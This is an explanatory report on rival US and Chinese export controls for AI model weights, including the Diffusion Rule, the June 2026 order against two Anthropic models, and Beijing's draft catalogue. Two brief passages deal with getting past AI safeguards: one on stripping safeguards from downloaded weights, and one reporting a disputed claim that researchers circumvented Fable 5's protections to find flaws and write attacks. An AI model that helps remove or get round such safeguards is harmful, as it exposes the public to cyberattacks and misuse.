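# What happens when rival powers both restrict the export of AI model weights

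## What are model weights, and how can a state stop them leaving the country?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns during training. They determine how the system behaves, and anyone with a copy of the files that store them can run the system. An export control is a legal rule that forbids a transfer abroad or requires a government licence for it. Governments have applied such rules to weapons, machine tools and computer chips for decades, and since 2025 they have begun to extend them to AI models. Mutual restriction means that two rival powers both restrict the export of weights. The only real case is the United States and China, and as of early December 2026 mutual restriction between them is only partly in place.

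A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by a series of large tables of weights, and produces a probability for each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights, over a vast quantity of text, until the probabilities get better. The program that does the multiplying is general-purpose and mostly free to download. Nearly all of what the developer spent on chips, electricity and research staff went into producing the weights.

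*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), a Stanford brief on Chinese models, counts a model as open-weight when anyone is free to download, use and modify its weights. The Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI are open-weight. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT models are closed-weight. Their files stay with the developer or its chosen partners, and customers get hosted access, meaning they use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) while it runs on somebody else's computers.

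Open-weight is a narrower idea than open-source, which in Nathan Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) also means releasing the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source asks for. Open-weight models can also carry licence conditions. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a licence that requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue passes $20 million in twelve months, to sign a separate agreement before using it commercially (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

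### How large the files are, and what it takes to run them

Each weight, or parameter, takes up a certain number of bits. Developers often train at 16 bits per weight and then round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, which saves memory at some cost in precision. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, and eight bits make a byte, so the storage works out as follows:

- at 4 bits: 2.8 trillion × 4 = 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes (TB)
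- at 8 bits: 2.8 trillion × 8 = 22.4 trillion bits, or 2.8 TB

The published files total 1.56 TB. This is a little over the 4-bit figure because the files mix 4-bit and 16-bit numbers, as the chipmaker AMD (2026) found when it examined them. Other leading open models are smaller. Based on the figures in *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro is roughly 890 GB and V4 Flash is under 170 GB. Developers of closed models often don't disclose even their models' size. Outside estimates for GPT-4 range from about 0.4 trillion to 1.8 trillion parameters, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026).

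Model weights are hard for customs officers to control. Kimi K3 fits on a single portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second.

Running the model is harder than storing it, because for practical purposes all the weights have to sit in the fast memory of the chips that do the multiplying. Kimi K3 divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, 896 to a layer, and uses only 16 of them for each word-piece (a word or part of one). Only about 104 billion weights are in use at a time, but different word-pieces use different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. AMD's engineers loaded the model onto eight of the company's MI355X accelerators, the specialised chips on which large models run, each with 288 GiB of memory (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes). The weights took up about 191 GiB on each chip, and the working memory for one conversation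 of a million word-pieces would add about 14 GiB more.

vLLM's *Kimi K3*, from the team behind a widely used program for running models, also gives eight chips as the minimum and advises several servers for real traffic. Moonshot AI, the developer, recommends 64 or more accelerators in its own *Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports that a user got the model running on sixteen chips of an earlier Nvidia generation. Huawei has announced support for the successor model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on its own Chinese-made systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

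A household could not run such a model, but a large company, a government or a well-funded university could, and export controls are usually aimed at these recipients. Many more people can run smaller models. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters takes up 28.8 GiB at 8 bits, according to figures in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), and fits on one accelerator with plenty of memory to spare.

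### Four ways that capability crosses a border

Downloading the weights is only one way for people to use a foreign model or reproduce its capabilities.

| Channel | What crosses the border | What the receiver ends up with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Downloading weights | The files | A working copy, to run and modify without the developer |
| Hosted access | Requests one way, answers the other | Use of the model for as long as the developer allows it |
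| Distillation | Answers in bulk, as training data for a second model | A different model with part of the first one's capability |
| Theft | The files, without the developer's consent | A working copy that the developer may not know about |

An export rule on weights directly closes only the first. The rule controls the file itself, whether the sender posts it on a disk or uploads it.

With hosted access, the weights stay where they are. The developer can see requests, refuse customers or shut the service down, and its supply of chips limits how many people it can serve. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. China's draft export list covers deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing them through an API,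 AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported. A government that wants to stop hosted access too has to write broader rules or interpret its existing ones more broadly. Washington did something similar in June 2026, when it used export law against two of Anthropic's closed models.

Distillation trains one model on another's output, so it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. In January 2025, DeepSeek published smaller models, some of them based on Alibaba's, that it had trained on the output of its own R1 model. One has 14 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. When a company distils a rival's model through the rival's API, no weights leave the rival's servers, so a rule on weights doesn't apply. The developer can look for suspicious bulk use and close accounts, and a state can forbid the practice, but both measures control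 the use of a service.

A licence requirement does not itself stop thieves, since they won't apply for a licence, but an export rule can add a penalty for theft and make careful storage a condition of receiving the weights. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a now-defunct January 2025 regulation from the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, allowed certain foreign companies to receive controlled weights without a licence only if they kept them in a facility that met specified guidelines.

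The same rule on weights would therefore affect the two countries differently. The leading American models are closed, and their developers already withhold the files for commercial reasons, so the rule would mostly restrict them from placing copies in data centres abroad. China's best-known models are open-weight, so the rule would stop their developers from publishing weights, which they now do routinely.

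### How an export control works

A state restricts exports by listing the items it controls. The American list gives each item a classification number, and the Diffusion Rule created one, 4E091, for the weights of models whose training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train them) exceeds a threshold. China's catalogue of controlled technologies bans the export of those it classes as prohibited and requires a licence for those it classes as restricted (Token Runner, *Beijing's Turn*, 2026).

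If the list requires a licence, the exporter applies for one, and officials consider the item, destination, recipient and intended use before they grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Regulators also write standing exceptions that let a shipment go ahead without an application if it meets set terms. The storage condition in the Diffusion Rule was part of one such exception, for companies headquartered in a short list of countries.

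The recipient, or end user, matters as much as the destination. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company's status depended on where it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters as well as on where it was located, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm counted as Chinese. Weights can be sent over a network without passing a border post where an official could check them, so the rule also made private companies do some of the checking. A cloud provider that helped a customer from outside the listed countries train a model above the threshold was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, and if so, to apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to get one.

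A transfer can also count as an export without crossing a border. Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If this rule were applied strictly to weights, a laboratory in San Francisco would need a licence before giving the files to a Chinese engineer on its staff. Regulators can exempt an item from the rule, and whether they exempt weights matters a good deal because AI laboratories hire from all over the world.

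The last method extends a country's rules to goods made abroad. Under American "foreign direct product" rules, an item produced abroad falls under US jurisdiction if its maker used certain American technology or equipment. The Diffusion Rule applied this to weights. If a company in, say, France trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to American control, the weights became subject to American control too, whatever their destination. The rule also covered versions of those weights that someone abroad had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) or compressed. A state can only do this while foreign developers depend on its equipment, and such a rule covers fewer models as more developers train on Huawei's chips.

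### Why nobody can recall a published file

All of these measures apply only to transfers that have not happened yet. Once a developer publishes weights, copies run without an internet connection and the developer cannot turn them off. Copies also spread quickly. On 27 July 2026, the day Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source has a full picture of where open models are, because users can run them on any sufficiently powerful machine. A government that wanted to recover the weights would also have to find the versions that users had modified. In September 2025, derivatives of Chinese models made up 63% of all new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

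Once weights are public, a state could still order a website to take the file down or forbid its own companies to use it, but neither step would affect copies already stored abroad. The law largely reflects this limit. American export regulations do not cover technology and software that are already public, and the Chinese draft also exempts what developers have already released as open source, AsiaOne reported.

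A control on an open-weight model therefore has to take effect before the upload. Moonshot has left time for this by launching models as hosted services before publishing their weights. It launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights some ten days later. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted that outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves before the weights were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed the same order in the autumn. Publishing a file exports it to everybody, so officials have no end user to vet, as they would in a usual licensing decision, and can only let the release go ahead or stop it.

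A halt on new releases would therefore also harm foreigners little at first and more over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Had Beijing halted all new releases that day, the rest of the world would have kept a model about three months behind the best closed ones, and would have noticed the loss only as the closed models pulled further ahead.

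### What is real so far

This report asks what the United States and China would each gain or lose if both restricted the export of model weights before release, what would happen to everyone else who uses their models, and whether the rivalry would become more or less dangerous. Some of this has already begun. China has required exporters to register in advance since 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). By 22 October, the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The United States took action in June 2026.

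China's list of controlled AI technologies is still a proposal, and Washington has no standing rule on weights now that the Diffusion Rule is gone. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November, twenty days after the registration duty began, so the duty has not stopped releases of the most capable Chinese models. Full mutual restriction has not happened yet, so the evidence about it has to come mostly from older export controls and from theory.

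## What has the United States restricted?

The US Commerce Department has applied export law to AI models twice. In January 2025 it issued a general rule on weight files, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. In June 2026 it sent a letter to Anthropic, and two of the company's models went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. The letter also covered hosted access, which the rule did not.

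### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which came out in the last week of the Biden administration, concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text, gives two main reasons for also restricting weights. First, a single leak could make a model impossible to recall. Second, a person who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build into the models they host, such as those that stop a model from helping with biological weapons.

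The threshold for category 4E091 was 10²⁶ training operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it. The count included later fine-tuning but not collecting and preparing the data.

The officials used training compute as a proxy for capability because, for a given model design, more compute goes with better performance. They set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of less capable models were already on computers worldwide and foreign suppliers offered equivalents, so controlling those weights would have achieved little. Compute is a rough proxy, however. The officials noted that developers of closed models were using unpublished algorithms to get more capability from the same compute, so a model below the threshold could be stronger than one above it.

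Open-weight models were exempt, however large. In January 2025 the bureau knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that, for the time being, publishing weights did more good than harm because it let small research groups study safety and small companies build products such as translation tools. Users could also fine-tune a published model without making it subject to the controls, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit.

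The threshold for controlling closed models also depended on the strongest open model. Under a note to 4E091, a closed model was not controlled if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If a developer published a model whose scores took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would rise from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶, and a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. The fine-tuning limit, which was the larger of 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the threshold, would rise to 10²⁶. Exporters could work out for themselves which side of the threshold a model was on, or ask the bureau.

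The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. It didn't matter who had published the better one, so a Chinese release could have freed American weights from American control. If the rule were in force today and Beijing stopped its companies from publishing weights, the American restriction would tighten without any change to its text. The threshold for needing a licence would rise much more slowly, because the best American open model trails the best Chinese one, and more and more American models would need a licence as laboratories kept training larger ones.

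### Who could receive the weights

Every export of weights above the threshold needed a licence, with one exception. The exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They could hold weights anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, if they stored the weights securely.

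For every other destination the bureau would start from a presumption of refusal. The rule let a large middle group of countries, including India, Israel and Poland, buy limited quantities of chips, but on weights it treated them the same as embargoed countries. A Polish company that wanted a copy of a controlled model faced the same presumption as a Chinese one, although Poland is a NATO ally. Both could still have used the model through an API, on which the bureau imposed no new restrictions. Officials said the rule was designed to control where the files were so that the rest of the world could keep using the models.

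The rule also exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 listed places from the deemed-export requirement, so the laboratory in San Francisco would not have needed a licence to show the files to its Chinese engineer.

The bureau was much less lenient about weights that foreign developers had trained on chips subject to American control. It claimed jurisdiction over them on the grounds that nobody could reach 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips. A developer could not remove the weights from control by training them further on other chips. It is doubtful that these controls would have worked against an unwilling developer, since the bureau would have had to find out which chips a foreign laboratory had used.

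### The withdrawal, and what is left

Exporters were due to start complying with the requirements on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Officials called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The press release did not repeal the Diffusion Rule, which had an odd legal status for the next eighteen months. Commerce sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). It also found that Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule against anybody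 was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule, because the government has five years to bring a case.

This ended on 19 November 2026, when Commerce formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule as part of a new rule on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rescission also removed 4E091. The main parts Commerce kept are an exception for chip manufacturing and its worldwide claim of authority over foreign-made chips.

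The American control list therefore no longer has a category for model weights, but Commerce still has the more general powers it used against Anthropic.

### The June 2026 letter

Commerce can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it what lawyers call an is-informed letter. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It doesn't publish the letters, which often come before a public rule.

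Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, was for approved organisations. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, although the Diffusion Rule had exempted such employees.

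Commerce did not order Anthropic to shut the models down, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* pointed out. The shutdown followed because the order defined its target by citizenship, which a user's internet address does not show. An address gives a rough location, so an online service can block a country fairly easily, but it cannot use the address to tell a French student in Chicago from an American one. A corporate customer may also have one Canadian among a hundred users on the same account. Anthropic said that it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, and serving even one foreign user without a licence would have broken the order. It switched both models off for everyone that evening.

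A company could in principle prepare for such an order by checking its users' passports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer without these controls would have to cut off all its users to comply with a ban on foreign nationals.

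The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarised, an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specifics, and that the technique it had seen amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws found that way were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

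Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but its account was specific enough for others to test, and the government published nothing to counter it. The company objected that this order had no transparent legal process behind it, but did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. It lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The requirement stayed in place for Fable 5, the version ordinary customers had been using. Commerce ended the whole order on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* recorded,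 and access returned the next day.

### Is using a model an export?

When a person in Toronto queries a model running in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. The Commerce Department still treated the exchange as a controlled release, which Mayer Brown's lawyers found hard to reconcile with the department's own record.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on the bureau's website, Commerce said that remote use of hosted software is not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that this applied only if foreign users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Cloud companies have relied on that position for years. The November 2026 rule narrows it but does not abandon it. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the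 bureau authority over remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers read the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks that authority now. The bill is some evidence of this but not proof, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has.

A second difficulty is whether the law covers models. American export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify that other item. Even the Diffusion Rule had controlled only weights, so if Commerce meant to control the model itself, it was doing so for the first time.

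The order requires a licence for every foreigner, whether in Canada or China. Commerce cited two powers for it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but they could find no precedent for using those grounds to justify a licence requirement this broad.

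The government's best argument probably rests on the condition attached to its old opinions. A model that writes working attack code for a user abroad has arguably sent that user controlled technology, much as an engineer would by email. Mayer Brown's lawyers offered a similarly narrow reading, in which Commerce was concerned with dangerous outputs and was not claiming power over AI models in general. But this argument supports controlling only the dangerous answers, and the order also stopped foreign customers from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as drafting a letter.

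Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to strike down the order as beyond the government's powers. Commerce then withdrew the order, leaving the suit with no current order to challenge. Whether the government had the power to issue it is therefore still unsettled, so any American company that sells access to a capable model has to consider that it could receive a similar letter.

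Is-informed letters are also hard to oversee. The GAO noted that agencies do not have to submit a rule to Congress if it is addressed to one identified party, and this exemption would probably cover these letters. Lawyers at Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could instead identify the technical features that worry it and then publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category on the American export control list. Developers would then at least know the threshold in advance.

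### Early access for the government, and GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed a milder executive order. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

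The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary this would be. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it had shown the government what its new models could do and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases.

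The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's lawyers reported speculation that the government was singling the company out. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic suggests a wider worry about hacking ability. It does not rule out a grudge against Anthropic, because the government made a request of OpenAI but gave Anthropic an order.

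Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice. A developer may refuse early access, but it now knows that Commerce can take a finished product off the market within hours. Outsiders cannot check how officials use this power. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

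### American open weights

None of these measures has restricted American developers who publish their weights. The Diffusion Rule exempted them, and the June letter concerned two closed models. The exemption was provisional, and the government promised to keep monitoring the risks of open models and to consider a response if those risks grew.

The United States might not need a new rule to start restricting open-weight releases. The exemption for published technology does not cover weights that a developer has not yet uploaded, so by the reasoning of the June letter, the Commerce Department could write to an American company shortly before a release and require a licence. The company would then have to get a worldwide licence or keep the weights private.

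## What has China restricted?

There are no reports so far that the Ministry of Commerce's registration requirement has stopped a model's weights from leaving China. Beijing's draft list would go further, mostly by regulating who holds a copy of a model, but developers could still publish weights after filing for a licence.

### The export catalogue and TikTok

China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology keep the catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export, which they have revised several times since 2001. The restricted list is much longer than the prohibited one, according to *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Ministry of Commerce's full edition of the catalogue, 商务部's *关于公布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2023), lists broad grounds for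 a ban, including national security, public morals and environmental protection.

Separate regulations require two applications for a restricted export. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, and the ministry has 30 working days to decide. The exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer until it has the letter. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself.

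The best-known use of the catalogue came in August 2020. The first Trump administration had ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business, and Microsoft and Oracle were bidding. On 28 August the two ministries revised the catalogue for the first time in twelve years. Among other changes, they restricted the export of technology that uses data analysis to recommend content to individual users. This described the algorithm that chooses TikTok's videos, though the entry named no company. ByteDance now needed a licence to sell the algorithm and said it would comply. No sale went through that year. When the American and Chinese governments agreed on the outline of a TikTok deal in September 2025, Chinese officials said ByteDance would license the algorithm to the American business and the Chinese government would review the export.

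Beijing controlled who could own or license the app's algorithm, but people outside China kept using the app. The 2026 draft treats AI models in much the same way.

### The talks of mid-2026

China was considering harsher options a few months earlier. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June 2026. The commerce ministry led the talks, which included the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that the ministry was also consulting companies about training data and chip designs. The curbs under discussion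 could have covered open-weight models and unreleased models, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*.

The October draft is close to the mild end of that range. It does not restrict hosted access, and it requires only a filing to publish weights. The ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand. They had good reason to argue for both points, since they sell access abroad and use open releases to win customers.

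### What Announcement No. 48 would control

Announcement No. 48 from the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministry would prohibit 14 and restrict 26, its spokesperson said in a question-and-answer session that the state broadcaster published the same day (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

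The technical limits are in an annex. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a magazine article by the journalist Rong Zhihui, a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world

The first number is the same as the threshold in the American AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese officials had easy access to that rule because the state think tank 赛迪智库 had translated it in *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), which the translators hoped would help government departments. The spokesperson said that China was drawing on international practice, but none of this proves that the ministry copied the figure.

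The ranking test has no American counterpart. It would cover an efficient model that reaches the frontier with little compute, which American officials had admitted their own threshold could miss. A model restricted in one month could later fall outside the test if rivals push it out of the top ten. Much also depends on which ranking officials use. One that counted only each company's best model would have more Chinese entries in its top ten than one that counted every version American laboratories sell.

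Export controls can also depend on a model's training data. Chinese law distinguishes "important data" from a higher category, "core data", which bears on national security and the lifelines of the economy. The draft would restrict the export of models trained on important data, whatever their size, and ban the export of models trained on core data, according to Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*.

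Two other prohibitions matter for AI. One covers high-performance agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The other covers technology that uses AI to generate and vary malicious code. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is restricted but not prohibited. Other agents become restricted at set levels of performance, such as the ability to break a task into a chain of 20 or more steps, with at least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps.

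The malicious-code entry could be the strictest part of the draft for general-purpose models. A model that is good at programming may also be good at writing attacks, and Washington acted against Anthropic in June over hacking ability. If officials decided that such a model contained the prohibited technology, its developer could not get a licence, even for an open release. So far nothing suggests that they read the entry so broadly. The spokesperson said that the vast majority of AI technology would remain free to export.

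Three provisions soften the restrictions:

- **Technology already public.** The catalogue would not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes.
- **Automatic licences.** Some exports of restricted technology would get a licence on filing, without case-by-case review. These include open-source release, computing centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad, and joint research that uses foreign resources.
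- **Hosted access.** API calls, apps, web pages and online software would fall outside the controls even when they run on a restricted model. So would small versions that run on a user's own device.

Unlike an exemption, an automatic licence requires the developer to file before the export, so officials learn of a release while they can still stop it.

### Kimi K3 and four routes abroad

Moonshot published Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, so the model is already exempt. To see how the draft would work, suppose the list had been in force the day before, when the files were still private.

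Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test, and meeting one test is enough. It probably meets the ranking test too, since its results were near the frontier when it came out and Rong places the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in the global top ten.

The compute test is less clear. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active weight for every word-piece of text. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion weights active at a time:

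- operations per word-piece: 6 × 104 billion = 624 billion
- word-pieces needed to reach 10²⁶ operations: 10²⁶ ÷ 624 billion ≈ 160 trillion

Developers in Singapore trained a model based on Alibaba's Qwen on 36 trillion word-pieces, according to *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the People's Daily (人民日报), the Communist Party's main newspaper. Training Kimi K3 on that much text would have taken about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a quarter of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. This estimate is rough and leaves out later stages of training, which add to the total. But it suggests why Beijing added a size test, since models that use only a few of their weights at a time can be very large without needing much compute. A closed American model of the same design might well have escaped the Diffusion Rule.

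Kimi K3 is therefore restricted. What Moonshot would have to do next depends on how the model goes abroad:

- **Public upload.** Moonshot files for an automatic licence and publishes the weights. After that the technology is public and the catalogue no longer covers it.
- **Licence to a foreign cloud.** Moonshot gives a company in, say, Frankfurt a private copy to run on its own servers. The ministry calls this local deployment overseas. It counts as a technology export and needs an ordinary licence, with a letter of intent before the two companies can negotiate.
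- **Moonshot's own servers abroad.** The weights leave China but stay with the developer. This is still an export, but the ministry regards the risk as relatively controllable and would allow an automatic licence. It is less clear whether servers that Moonshot rents from a foreign company would count as its own.
- **API from servers in China.** The weights do not move, so Moonshot needs no licence.

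Only the second route leads to a case-by-case review, and a developer willing to publish can easily avoid it. If the ministry refused the licence for Frankfurt, Moonshot could publish the weights under the automatic licence, and the German company could download them the next day. Moonshot could still charge large hosts, as it does under Kimi K3's actual licence, because the technology would already be public.

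The draft would therefore matter most to developers that keep their weights private. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is a closed model, so the exemption for public technology does not cover it. Baidu could sell a foreign bank access to ERNIE 5.0 without a licence, but would need one to install the model in the bank's own data centre. The draft would thus make it easier to release a model publicly than to sell it privately to a foreign company. An open developer would face the same licence requirement for any new version it keeps private.

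### Registration, and the missing final list

The registration duty will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers three kinds of transaction: transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and putting its owner or controller under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other kinds by notice. Exporters decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list. If it is, they enter the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value in an online system. The duty also applies to exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

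Registration is officially a way of collecting information, but Chinese state media have made it sound more like permission. Stan quoted a post on Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which said DeepSeek and MiniMax had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. If the ministry can withhold registration, China in effect already has a licensing system for weights, but otherwise the companies have only submitted information. Nobody has reported a refusal, which would show that the ministry has this power.

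Either way, Chinese companies have continued to release weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were public by 22 October. The 人民日报 article that gave the Singapore figure celebrated Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest open model in the world and put total downloads of Chinese open models above ten billion. The party's newspaper probably would not boast of this if the leadership meant to end open releases soon.

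Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and no final list had appeared by early December. Earlier revisions suggest how long it may take. 商务部's *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022) set a deadline of 28 January 2023 for comments on the last full revision, and the ministry published the result on 21 December, almost eleven months later. A smaller revision on battery technology was published in July 2025, about five and a half months after comments closed. Similar intervals would put the AI list between spring and autumn 2027, though a dispute with Washington could speed it up.

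### Beijing's reasons

The ministry gives two main reasons for the AI entries, safety and openness. On safety, the spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministry cites openness as the reason for the automatic licences. It also promised easier terms for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report on the same briefing by two journalists at the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the ministry's assurance that the revision was routine and not aimed at any country.

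Other Chinese commentary puts more weight on keeping valuable technology at home. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes analysts who said that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and needs to keep core technologies from leaving the country. Rong traces the policy to Manus, a Chinese start-up that became famous for its AI agent in the spring of 2025. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the government ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus confirmed that it was independent again.

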